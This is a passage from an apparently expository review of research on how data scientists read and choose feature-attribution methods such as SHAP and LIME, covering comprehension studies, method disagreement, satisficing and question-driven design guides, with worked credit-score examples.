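| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Some of the people who repeated the title may have known more than they wrote, since the survey took about 44 minutes and gave them little reason to write a careful definition. The answers in the bottom row are harder to excuse, because many of these participants thought the scores were the model's predictions or the actual outcomes in the data. The percentages combine both tools, so they don't show how well people understood SHAP in particular.

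People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. People with longer experience and people who read the plots more accurately were also less willing to deploy the model. How well people thought they understood the plots correlated moderately with how well they read them (0.49). More experienced people were less likely to find the explanations reasonable, but this correlation was weak (−0.17), although Kaur and colleagues call it strong. They had not preregistered any of these analyses. The link with experience also had clear exceptions. A participant with two months of experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years saw no red flags in scrambled GAM plots.

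The study was also limited to one tabular dataset and a single session, and Kaur and colleagues found it hard to separate a general grasp of the plots from a deeper understanding of the scores. Every group saw explanations, so the survey can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared performance with and without explanations, and its first experiment found no significant difference in task accuracy.

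A year later, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis written with the bank ING, partially replicated the study by adapting its observed sessions to credit data. The ten data scientists noticed two of the seven problems on average. Nine noticed the spike caused by filled-in missing values, but only two noticed the redundant features and one the duplicate categories.

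Baghele's participants were more cautious in other respects. They rated their understanding at 4.9 out of 7 but their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85, partly because they thought it wasn't accurate enough. None cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it. They were also good at picking out a tool's real capabilities from a list, whereas many people in the 2020 survey expected things that no such tool could do, such as automatic checks for social bias.

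Baghele found little misuse of the tools but much "disuse", in which people notice a problem and don't pursue it. One participant wondered aloud why a GAM curve jumped, gave top ratings for understanding and reasonableness, and moved on. Another researcher might have called this taking the plot at face value, so the two studies may differ partly in how they label the same behaviour. They had only 11 and 10 participants, too few to show how common each kind of behaviour is.

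### What a SHAP value leaves out

A correct description of SHAP's score axis would say that it shows how far a feature moved this prediction from the average prediction, after the features have shared the credit for their interactions. In a linear model with independent features there are no interactions to share. Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value is then simply

attribution = coefficient × (value − mean)

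Suppose a model adds 2 points to a credit score for each year in work. An applicant has worked for 3 years, and the average is 5. Her attribution for years in work is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so her score is 4 points lower than it would be with the average time in work. If she sees this plotted as a negative bar, she might conclude that her work history counts against her, or even that a shorter one would raise her score. But another year in work would raise her score by 2 points, and her attribution would rise from −4 to −2.

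The attribution also doesn't show how much a change would matter. She would get the same −4 if the coefficient were 4 and she were one year below the average, or if the coefficient were −1 and she were four years above it. In the second case, another year would lower her score. If she knows her own value and the mean, she can recover the coefficient by dividing −4 by −2, her value minus the mean, but only because the model is linear. If the baseline group averaged one year in work, her attribution would be +4.

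A reader can mistake a correct attribution for the answer to a question it doesn't address. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, call this over-interpreting unspecified information.

The survey participants who mistook attribution scores for predictions made a simpler mistake. If the average credit score is 50 and the applicant's other features add 10 points, her score is 56 even with the −4 attribution. Whether she gets the loan depends on the bank's threshold.

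The units also cause confusion. For a classifier like the one in the 2020 study, the SHAP package normally reports contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite. A contribution of −1 in log-odds lowers a 50% chance of repayment to 27%, but it lowers a 95% chance only to 87%. Bars of the same length can therefore represent a large change in probability for one applicant and a small one for another. *Are logistic models really interpretable* deals with the problems caused by converting log-odds to probabilities, and notes that experts also misread some model explanations.

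Global plots leave out even more. The SHAP package and InterpretML rank features by the average absolute size of their contributions over the training data, a method that *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes as makeshift. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the ranking can't show whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Averaging also hides features that matter a lot to a few people. Suppose one feature adds 2 points to half of the applicants' scores and subtracts 2 from the rest, so its average absolute contribution is 2. Another feature subtracts 9.5 points from the scores of one applicant in twenty and adds half a point to everyone else's, for an average of 0.95. The second feature ranks lower, but it could be the main reason some of the applicants who lose 9.5 points are refused.

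People also draw mistaken conclusions about the world beyond the model when they assume that a feature with a large attribution must affect the real outcome. Suppose that people with more savings are more likely to repay their loans and also tend to own more expensive phones. The bank has no record of savings, so its model uses the price of the phone and adds 2 points for every $100. An applicant has a $300 phone, and the average is $500, so she again gets an attribution of −4. A phone costing $100 more would raise her score by 2 points, but it wouldn't make her more likely to repay.

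A feature can even get a large attribution when changing it has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the bank does record savings, and the model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of savings and doesn't use phone prices. The applicant has saved $3,000, against an average of $5,000, so her score is 4 points below average. If phone prices are perfectly correlated with savings, SHAP's conditional rule, which accounts for this correlation, assigns −2 to her savings and −2 to her phone. Either one is enough to work out her score, so the rule splits the −4 equally between them. The interventional rule, which ignores the correlation, assigns −4 to savings and nothing to the phone.

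### Attributions in business research

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) looked for this confusion between model and world in 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 56 of them from leading journals. SHAP appeared in 94% of the papers and LIME in 13%. Nearly all the papers (97.8%) discussed how important the features were, and 75.4% discussed the direction of their effects.

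Both can be legitimate ways to describe a model. Wang and colleagues classed a paper as problematic if it went on to treat the attributions as evidence about the outcome itself, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. By this standard, 42.5% of the papers were problematic. The rate was 16.1% in the leading journals, which implies about 54% in the rest of the sample.

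Wang and colleagues classified the papers by combining manual coding with a language model's review of each paper, then reconciling the disagreements. The result depends on how one reads a paper's wording. One of their typical examples of a problematic claim is about the ranking of features "in predicting" an outcome, which a sympathetic reader could take as a statement about the model. The overall percentage also depends on the mix of papers from leading journals and elsewhere. The practice is clearly common, but the figure of 42.5% is not very precise.

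Other claims on their list are wrong even about the model. One is that a variable promotes the outcome when its SHAP values are positive and suppresses it when they are negative. The applicant with 3 years in work is a counterexample, since her attribution is negative although more years raise her score. Another is that features with a positive average SHAP value should be chosen because they have positive effects. In a linear model, every feature's average SHAP value is zero, whatever its coefficient, if the average covers the same people as the baseline, because the values for people above the feature's mean cancel out the values for those below it.

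A better way to find the direction of a feature's effect on the model's predictions is to check whether larger values of the feature go with larger SHAP values across many people. With a coefficient of 2, applicants with 3 years in work get a SHAP value of −4 and those with 7 years get +4, so a plot of SHAP values against years in work for all applicants slopes upwards.

Saying that SHAP attributions are meant to describe only the model doesn't justify the papers' conclusions, which are about customers and hotel guests. Wang and colleagues don't dispute that if a model relies on phone prices, SHAP is right to report it. But a researcher who limited their claims to the model would have to write that a particular model predicts higher satisfaction for guests with certain features, and a hotel manager couldn't safely act on that.

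The papers' authors would do better to argue that a model can't predict well without learning something about the world, so an explanation of an accurate model is at least some evidence. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data, where they knew the true formula behind each outcome. They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, how strongly the features were correlated, and how many curved terms and interactions the formula contained. For each dataset, they searched for the most accurate model they could train and compared its explanations with the truth in two ways:

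- *Direction:* when a feature changes, does its attribution move the same way as the true outcome? The score is the share of cases in which it does, with some allowance for negligible effects.
- *Strength:* does the ranking of features by importance match the ranking that the same explanation method gives for the true formula? The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings.

On average, both methods did well, and SHAP did better than LIME, but the results for some datasets were much worse. SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing. A researcher with one real dataset doesn't know the true formula, so she can't tell from the explanation whether hers is one of the bad cases.

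More accurate models had better explanations, and SHAP's direction score was about 0.10 higher when accuracy was 5 percentage points higher. But high accuracy didn't guarantee a reliable explanation. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of one another, and used SHAP to rank each model's features. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. A feature's rank typically varied less, by about a tenth of the number of features. Correlation between features was the main cause of mismatches with the truth, which fits the proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* about ranking correlated features.

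Researchers can partly check SHAP's feature ranking by comparing several accurate models. Where the models agreed more on the ranking, it also tended to be closer to the truth (correlation 0.79). The check was much less useful for the direction of a feature's effect (correlation 0.33). Comparing only the models' predictions showed almost nothing about whether the ranking was right. Averaging SHAP values across the ten models improved the direction scores, and averaging LIME over repeated runs improved both its ranking and direction scores, but the scores on some datasets were still poor.

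These simulations leave out hidden causes, which real data often has. The true formula used only features available to the model, so nothing corresponded to the unrecorded savings behind the phone prices. With a hidden cause like that, all ten models could rely on phone prices and agree perfectly, and a researcher would still be wrong to conclude that a better phone makes someone more likely to repay. Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses and then testing them with more rigorous methods.

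### Newer comprehension tests

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that attribution plots can confuse experts. *FINCH* (2025) tested a new way of showing feature interactions on people who had a lot of machine-learning experience and knew SHAP well. All of them struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One participant thought that SHAP helped people understand the model, two thought it might mislead them, and another found the plot too difficult. These findings are opinions and reports of difficulty, so they don't show how often people drew a wrong conclusion.

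Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, measured understanding with a task that has right answers. They showed people the facts of a case and asked them to predict the model's output. The 335 participants were members of the public working online, and each saw cases from one of three datasets (on wine quality, forest types or income) with only five features per case. One group got no explanations. A second group saw importance scores, which showed how strongly each feature supported the model's output but left out any evidence against it. A third group saw full attributions, with bars pointing towards one output or the other. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases and learned the right answer after each one. They then predicted 18 cases with the explanations on screen and 18 without. (The group with no explanations did both sets without them.)

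People who had practised with either kind of explanation did better than those who had none, even after the explanations were removed. While the explanations were on screen, people did clearly better with full attributions than with no explanation, and slightly better than with importance scores. These patterns held in general, but which differences were statistically significant varied by dataset.

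To find out how people were reasoning, Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 20 students to think aloud during the same kind of task. They turned the students' strategies into small computer models and looked for the one that best fitted each online participant's answers. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants. For everyone else who saw full attributions, the best fit was adding up the bars on each side and choosing the output with the larger total.

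Importance scores led to more varied reasoning. In 37–39% of sessions, people seemed to work out from memory which way each feature pushed the output and then add up the scores. In 22–35%, their answers fitted a strategy that ignored the scores and relied on a few features that had seemed useful before. In another 3–7%, they seemed to treat the pattern of scores as if it were the data, for instance by choosing one output whenever acidity looked more important than alcohol. These shares are estimates, since the researchers inferred the strategies from people's answers. They still suggest that leaving negative contributions out of a display makes an explanation look simpler but makes it harder to use.

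This result conflicts less with the 2020 study than it might seem. SHAP values and the baseline add up to the prediction, so a participant can usually get the right answer by adding up the bars, even if she believes that −4 for years in work means that working longer is harmful. The tests without explanations are better evidence of understanding, because people had to use what they had learned about the features. In those tests, only 32–65% of the people who had practised with full attributions still seemed to add up contributions. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, about a third of those who took it, so their results provide little evidence about the people who found the explanations hardest to follow.

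The way attributions are drawn also affects how well people read them. Collaris, Liang and Willemsen ran two experiments with 546 participants to compare bar charts, force plots and waterfall plots, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended. Although the questions tested what waterfall plots are designed to show, people did just as well with bar charts. They seemed to do worse with force plots, whatever their skills or experience. The participant who wanted calipers in the 2020 study was looking at a force plot, so poor chart design may account for some of the disadvantage that SHAP users had there.

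Plots can also be paired with a written summary. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports on an earlier survey by the same researchers, in which people preferred LIME or SHAP plots with a ChatGPT-written summary to the plots alone. The researchers conclude that the text improved comprehension, but they asked people only how understandable the display seemed. The data scientists in the 2020 sessions also thought they understood their plots, but missed most of the faults in the data. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts interpret SHAP and two other kinds of explanation, but its stated aims were to assess usability and satisfaction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed.

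A harder test would show people the attribution of −4 and ask how another year in work would change the applicant's score. A display could help by printing her 3 years beside the average of 5 and the model's prediction for 4 years. For the phone, the same display would correctly show that a more expensive one raises the score. It couldn't show that the phone has no effect on repayment, because neither the model nor SHAP contains that information.

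## Why practitioners choose methods they cannot read

Unlike participants in the comprehension studies, data scientists choose their own explanation methods at work, and many say they choose based on convenience. For their position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project involving explanations. Nine had used only glass-box models, and the other 34 had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could give more than one reason for their choice.

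| Reason for choosing the method | Post-hoc users (34) | Glass-box users (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Popular | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% | 33.3% |

None of these answers is about whether the method suited the question practitioners wanted to answer. Someone who picked SHAP to break down a credit score may have had no way to say so. The survey shows that people cite convenience more often than research backing, but it can't show how often they considered whether the method suited their question.

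Popularity can't fully explain these choices either. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation, but its 24 users named 16 different techniques. If everyone had simply picked what was popular, most of them would have chosen the same two or three. They may have followed the habits of their own research field or copied a colleague. Moshkovitz and colleagues also allow that some of the variety may reflect real differences between tasks.

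The 52.9% who cited ease or documentation are only 18 of 34 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the share could easily be off by 17 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. About 70% of the post-hoc users worked in academia and only six people in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

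### Not knowing how to check an explanation

Users of post-hoc methods usually have no more reliable explanation to compare theirs with. In the same survey, 44.1% of post-hoc users said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Fewer hadn't known how to set the method's parameters (26.5%) or which method to choose (23.5%).

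People most often checked explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge (44.1%) or running sanity checks specific to the problem (38.2%). Another 35.3% used a quantitative metric, and 11.8% ran a user study. Five people did no check because the explanations matched what they expected, and three others did none and weren't sure whether the explanations were correct.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is a poor test of its faithfulness. If a credit model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd to a loan officer, while an unfaithful one that lists income and debt will look fine. A user who checks explanations this way will tend to drop the methods that reveal faults in her model. Still, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, including some who must have had no idea whether the explanations were right.

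Moshkovitz and colleagues write that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that metrics matter for real work. That may be true, but it is an inference, since the survey didn't ask people why they had avoided metrics. The answers are equally consistent with people not having heard of the metrics or not having had time to learn them. It is also an inference, though a natural one, that people who can't judge the quality of an explanation will judge what they can see, such as the documentation and the number of other users.

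### Many new methods, few tests with users

Researchers keep adding to the list of methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 explainability papers from recent editions of three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. A new method was the main contribution of 77% of the papers. Only 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability, while 56% tested faithfulness.

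When the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, they agreed with the language model on 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. The percentages also cover more than post-hoc methods, since about half the papers were mainly about models interpretable by design and only a quarter were mainly about explaining black boxes. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, which the count left out. They were also somewhat more common (19–20%) in smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference.

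The count shows that practitioners who read these papers will find many new methods but little about whether people understand those methods. It doesn't show that having so many methods causes practitioners to choose popular tools. They could instead look for a good review, a possibility the survey didn't cover.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put definitions and evaluation ahead of further methods, though they don't call for a pause. They discuss three objections:

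- Many existing methods are broken, so it may be better to abandon them and try new ones than to build theory around them. They reply that the groundwork they have in mind is a set of clear goals and tests for future methods, which doesn't require proving theorems about old ones.
- New methods can give practitioners useful results quickly, even without much rigor, while theory may take years. They accept this but expect sound principles to save more effort in the long run.
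- Deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone could explain why it worked, and explainability could do the same. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because researchers could see accuracy improve. Explainability has no such measure.

The last reply is the strongest, and it also applies to individual users. A data scientist can choose between two prediction models by keeping the one that makes fewer errors on new data, but she has no similar score for choosing between two explanation methods that disagree.

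### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanation methods in their daily work at three American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. These figures rely on recollection, and the researchers recruited participants through mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so other data scientists may compare methods less often.

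The interviews also covered what counts as a disagreement. Nearly everyone (24 of 25) thought it made no sense to compare the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions are different quantities. Most said that two explanations disagree if they have different top features (84%), give those features different signs (76%) or put them in a different order (72%). For 64%, the relative order of particular features also mattered, such as whether salary counted for more than credit score.

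Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Take the refused applicant's attributions from the loan example: credit score −0.35, income −0.25, debt −0.15 and length of employment +0.10. Suppose a second method, on a different scale, gives her credit score −4, her employment +3, her income −2 and her debt −1. The measures rank features by size and ignore the sign, so with k = 3 the top features are

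- first method: credit score, income, debt
- second method: credit score, employment, income

Credit score and income are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position. Only credit score qualifies, so it is 1/3. *Sign agreement* counts shared features with the same sign, and it is 2/3 because credit score and income are negative in both explanations. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign, so it is 1/3.

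The other two measures compare how the methods order the features the user cares about. If the user cares about all four, there are six pairs, and the two methods order four of them the same way, so *pairwise rank agreement* is 4/6. They differ on whether employment matters more than income or debt. The *rank correlation* (Spearman's) is 0.4, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite orders. Krishna and colleagues treat a disagreement as more than trivial if the correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. By these thresholds, the two explanations disagree on all six measures, although in both the credit score is the main reason for the refusal.

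The researchers then applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) to models trained on four datasets. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so little of the disagreement comes from random noise.

| Data | Black box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 7 facts about each criminal defendant | Neural network | 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants |
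| German Credit: 20 facts about each loan applicant | Neural network | As much disagreement as on COMPAS, or more |
| News: the words in a sentence | Neural network for text | Rank agreement under 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs divided into large regions | Neural network for images | LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of top features, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| The same photographs, pixel by pixel | Same network | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

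The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the measure. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a feature agreement of around 0.7 does not show that two methods have found the same thing. Rank agreement is much stricter, and random rankings would score only 14% on it. Measures that give partial credit when a feature is a place or two out of position showed slightly less disagreement.

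The researchers also trained a logistic regression and two tree-based models on the COMPAS and credit data. The methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method makes different errors. They also suggest that more features leave more room for disagreement, which could explain why the methods disagreed more on the credit data than on COMPAS. But overall disagreement didn't change drastically when they added two datasets, one with 128 features.

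Some methods disagree because they measure different things, not because of approximation errors. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which also measures contributions. Methods from different pairs disagreed, even on the logistic regression. The six measures can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from one caused by a method failing, and neither can a data scientist who sees only two bar charts.

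### How people pick a winner

Krishna and colleagues next asked 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations. Twelve of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained why the neural network had predicted that a particular defendant was at high risk of reoffending. Participants said how much the two charts agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, which one they would rely on.

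In 68% of responses, people judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. This isn't an estimate of how often explanations conflict, because the researchers handpicked the cases. They say in the main text that they chose cases with strong disagreement, but in an appendix they say that they chose, for each pair of methods, the defendant with the highest rank correlation, which would make the charts as similar as possible.

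When people had to choose, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- *The method's reputation (33%).* People preferred a method because it had a better theory, was more stable or came from a more recent paper, without mentioning the charts in front of them.
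- *Intuition (32%).* People chose the chart that fitted their expectations, for example because it gave weight to the number of prior crimes.
- *The type of data (23%).* People said that LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data, often as their only reason.

The rule about tabular data may have arisen because analysts often use tree-based models for tables. Trees have no useful gradients, so LIME and SHAP, which don't need them, are natural choices. But the black box in this study was a neural network, and all six methods could run on it. Familiarity also made up a quarter of the reasons people gave for choosing KernelSHAP.

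Choosing by intuition is riskier. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and said the underlying data might be biased. If the network did rely on those features, that chart would be the most valuable in the study, and anyone who chose a more reasonable-looking chart would miss the problem.

A theoretical argument can be a good reason to prefer a method if the theory concerns the property the user needs. The study gave participants little chance to reason that way. The introduction described each method in about a sentence, with a link to its paper, and told people they needn't understand more than that. It described integrated gradients as a version of the gradient that satisfies two axioms. This may have influenced the people who chose it, since 86% of their reasons were that its paper was better. Participants also had no task, such as advising the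 defendant or auditing the network, so "it depends" was arguably the best answer available.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about disagreements in their own work. Of the 19 who used explanation methods and answered, 14 had seen disagreements, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention. Seven of the 14 settled disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, the most recent one or the one with the best documentation. Another five had no clear way to settle them, and one hoped that "research community can provide some guidance". Only two used a metric such as fidelity to the model. The paper reports that 86% of participants relied on rules of thumb or were unsure what to do, but that is 12 people out of 14.

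People in both this study and the ICML survey cited ease of use and documentation, so these reasons are more likely to be common. But both studies rely on what people say about their own choices, and neither observed people choosing methods for a real project. Someone who inherited SHAP from a colleague's code might later describe it as the more rigorous method.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

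People who use rules of thumb aren't necessarily careless. According to the theory of bounded rationality, people have limited time, information and attention, so they seldom compare all their options. They *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that meets their standards. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, give the example of a diner who orders the most popular dish in a delivery app instead of reading the whole menu. They proposed that data scientists treat explanations the same way, and tested this in an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners.

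All participants worked on the 1994 census data in an online programming notebook and answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they could best do without or why the model had got a case wrong. The researchers assigned each person to one of five groups. Two groups got fixed plots, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Two more got interactive tools, one Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM and the other Google's What-If Tool with SHAP. The control group got an ordinary notebook with no ready-made explanations.

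| | Control | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Minutes spent on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The control group took four to six times as long and scored 15 to 18 percentage points higher. Before collecting data, Kaur and colleagues had registered a prediction that fixed plots would make people faster and less accurate. They had also predicted that interactive tools would make people slow down and think. Instead, people spent as little time with the interactive tools as with the fixed plots, found them more tiring, and did no better. One What-If Tool user complained of too many colours, words and toggles.

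The scores with explanations were close to what random guessing would produce. Each question had five options, two of them correct, so guessing would score 40%, and all four groups scored near that. Three of the five options counted as "plausible", so guessing would also produce 60% plausible answers, and the SHAP group gave 55%. A high share of plausible answers is therefore weak evidence of satisficing. The mistakes people made are better evidence, because their wrong but plausible answers were mostly the ones that looked obvious on the plots, as one would expect from people who glanced at a plot and moved on.

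The experiment compared ready-made explanations with explanations that people had to put together themselves, so it does not show that people understand a model better without explanations. The control group's hints included code for ranking the features and a link to a tool for explaining single predictions, and this group read more documentation and wrote more code than the others. The questions may also have favoured the control group, because each one included a wrong answer designed to tempt people who were looking at the plots. For at least one question, the control group saw the plot only if they opened the hint.

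Because the researchers assigned the tools, the experiment can't show why anyone chooses SHAP over another method. It concerns how people read and use explanations they already have, so extending it to the choice of method is an inference. The reasons in the ICML survey do sound like satisficing, since people can settle on a popular, well-documented method without comparing the alternatives. But people would give the same reasons if they had thought carefully and decided that a well-supported tool was best, or if their manager expected SHAP plots.

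Kaur and colleagues' version of the theory is also hard to refute, because they hold that people are always boundedly rational and differ only in how much. When the interactive tools failed to make people more careful, Kaur and colleagues attributed this to bounded rationality too, arguing that people take shortcuts to escape a burdensome tool. To test directly whether the theory explains how people choose methods, researchers could let data scientists pick from several and vary how long it takes to learn about each one. If the data scientists are satisficing, they should compare more methods when learning about each one takes less time.

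Two exploratory analyses by Kaur and colleagues suggest why people might stay with a method they misread. Participants who found their setup easier to use put in less effort and needed fewer hints. Across all groups, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). That correlation is weak, but if it holds more generally, a data scientist can't rely on her own sense of understanding to tell whether she has picked the wrong method, and a tool may seem like a good choice just because it feels easy.

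### When a familiar tool is a reasonable choice

There are still good reasons to choose the popular tool. Comparing 16 attribution techniques, each with its own settings, could take longer than building the model. A widely used package has had many users to find its bugs, and colleagues are more likely to recognize its plots. Sticking to one tool also gives people time to learn it. In the 2024 experiment, people with more hours of practice, either with explanation tools in general or with the one they were using, were less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the plot. But experience explained only about 9% of the variation, and it didn't stop people from satisficing in other ways.

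Rules of thumb can also give the right answer. Kaur and colleagues describe a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and a 37-year-old passenger whom it classifies as a survivor. A user might quickly and correctly guess that lowering the fare from about $53 to $10 would reverse the prediction, since cheap cabins were on the lower decks. An equally sensible-sounding but wrong guess is that raising the age to 70 would reverse it, since older passengers were less likely to survive. It fails because the passenger was travelling first class. The user can check either guess by changing the number and running the model again.

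The safety of the default therefore depends partly on what people do after reading the explanation. In the ICML survey, 52.9% of post-hoc users wanted to debug or improve a model. They can treat an attribution as a lead to check. If SHAP suggests that a credit model relies on a faulty column, the developer can correct the column, retrain the model and see whether the predictions improve. A method that sometimes points to the wrong column wastes some of the developer's time but does little other harm.

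More people (58.8%) wanted to understand patterns in their data, and the same share wanted to increase trust. People with these goals have no such quick check, so mistakes like those in the business research papers can go unnoticed.

Popularity is also weaker evidence than it seems. It is a strong recommendation only if many users have tested the method independently. Nearly a quarter of the post-hoc users surveyed hadn't tested their explanations at all, and those who chose a method because others used it made it more popular without adding evidence that it works. Good documentation can save a data scientist days of work in getting SHAP to run, but it doesn't ensure that they will catch problems. Participants in the 2020 census study had a printed tutorial and still missed most of the faults in the data.

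Using a familiar tool is hardest to defend when the person receiving the explanation can't test it. A bank that already uses SHAP for debugging could easily send the same numbers to an applicant it rejected. She has no access to the model, so she can't check whether acting on them would help.

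## Written guidance for choosing a method

One data scientist in the study by Krishna and colleagues hoped that researchers would provide guidance for cases where explanations conflict. Several written guides now exist. Some start from the question a user asks, and others from the user's role or field. A more mathematical approach is to score and rank the methods.

### Starting from the user's question

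In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that people might ask about a machine-learning model. They first used published surveys to sort explanation methods by what the user sees, such as rules, feature importance or examples, and worked out which questions each kind could answer. Earlier research on context-aware software had already identified "How", "Why", "Why not" and "What if" questions. By matching these to the methods, Liao and colleagues found two more types. "How to be that" asks what would have to change to get a different prediction, and "How to still be this" asks what could change without affecting the prediction. They also added three types about the training data, the output and the model's performance, making nine in all.

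They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what the users of their products ask. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Another 22 made sense only for a particular product, and the last 24 led to five new kinds of question in an "Others" category. The nine types fit fairly well, but the designers were reporting other people's questions, mostly those of business users, and nobody asked refused loan applicants for theirs.

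A year later, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a guide. A design team collects questions from users, sorts them by type, looks up techniques for the most important types, and designs and tests the explanations. The table below shows most of the techniques they suggest, with loan questions added as illustrations.

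| Question type | Example for a loan | Suggested techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Global how | How does the model judge applicants in general? | Global feature importance, partial dependence plots, surrogate trees, rule lists |
| Why | Why did the bank refuse me? | LIME, SHAP, LOCO, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | Why didn't the bank approve me? | CEM, prototype counterfactuals, ProtoDash applied to approved customers |
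| How to be that | What would have got me the loan? | CEM, counterfactuals, DiCE |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before I lost my approval? | CEM, Anchors |
| What if | What if I earned $5,000 more? | Partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects, What-If Tool |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy measures, uncertainty estimates, model documentation |
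| Data | Whose records did the bank train it on? | Data documentation |
| Output | What does the score mean? | Model documentation |

LOCO leaves out one feature at a time, Anchors finds if-then rules, and ProtoDash picks typical examples. The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) looks for features whose presence or absence would change the prediction, and DiCE generates several different counterfactuals.

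Some rows of the table need care. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction at each level of income, so it can't show how an extra $5,000 would change one applicant's prediction. The What-If Tool can, because it reruns the model on her changed application. Liao and colleagues call the table only a suggestion and advise designers to work out the details with data scientists.

### Taking the loan applicant through the guide

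Suppose the refused applicant asks, "Why did the bank refuse me?" A designer at the bank who follows the guide must still make several judgments.

1. *What is she asking?* Her question looks like a "Why". But a loan decision has only two outcomes, so "Why didn't the bank approve me?" means much the same thing, and that wording leads to the "Why not" row and different techniques. If she really wants to know how to get the loan next time, she needs "How to be that".
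2. *What kind of explanation should she get?* The "Why" row offers important features, a rule that guarantees the refusal, or similar customers with the same result. The designer has to decide which would mean most to her.
3. *Which technique?* If the designer chooses features, LIME and SHAP are in the same row, although they can rank features in opposite orders, as with the 2-by-3 rectangle. The "Why" category is too broad to separate a question about slopes from one about contributions.
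4. *Which settings?* With SHAP, somebody has to choose the baseline, and this alone can decide whether her income comes first.
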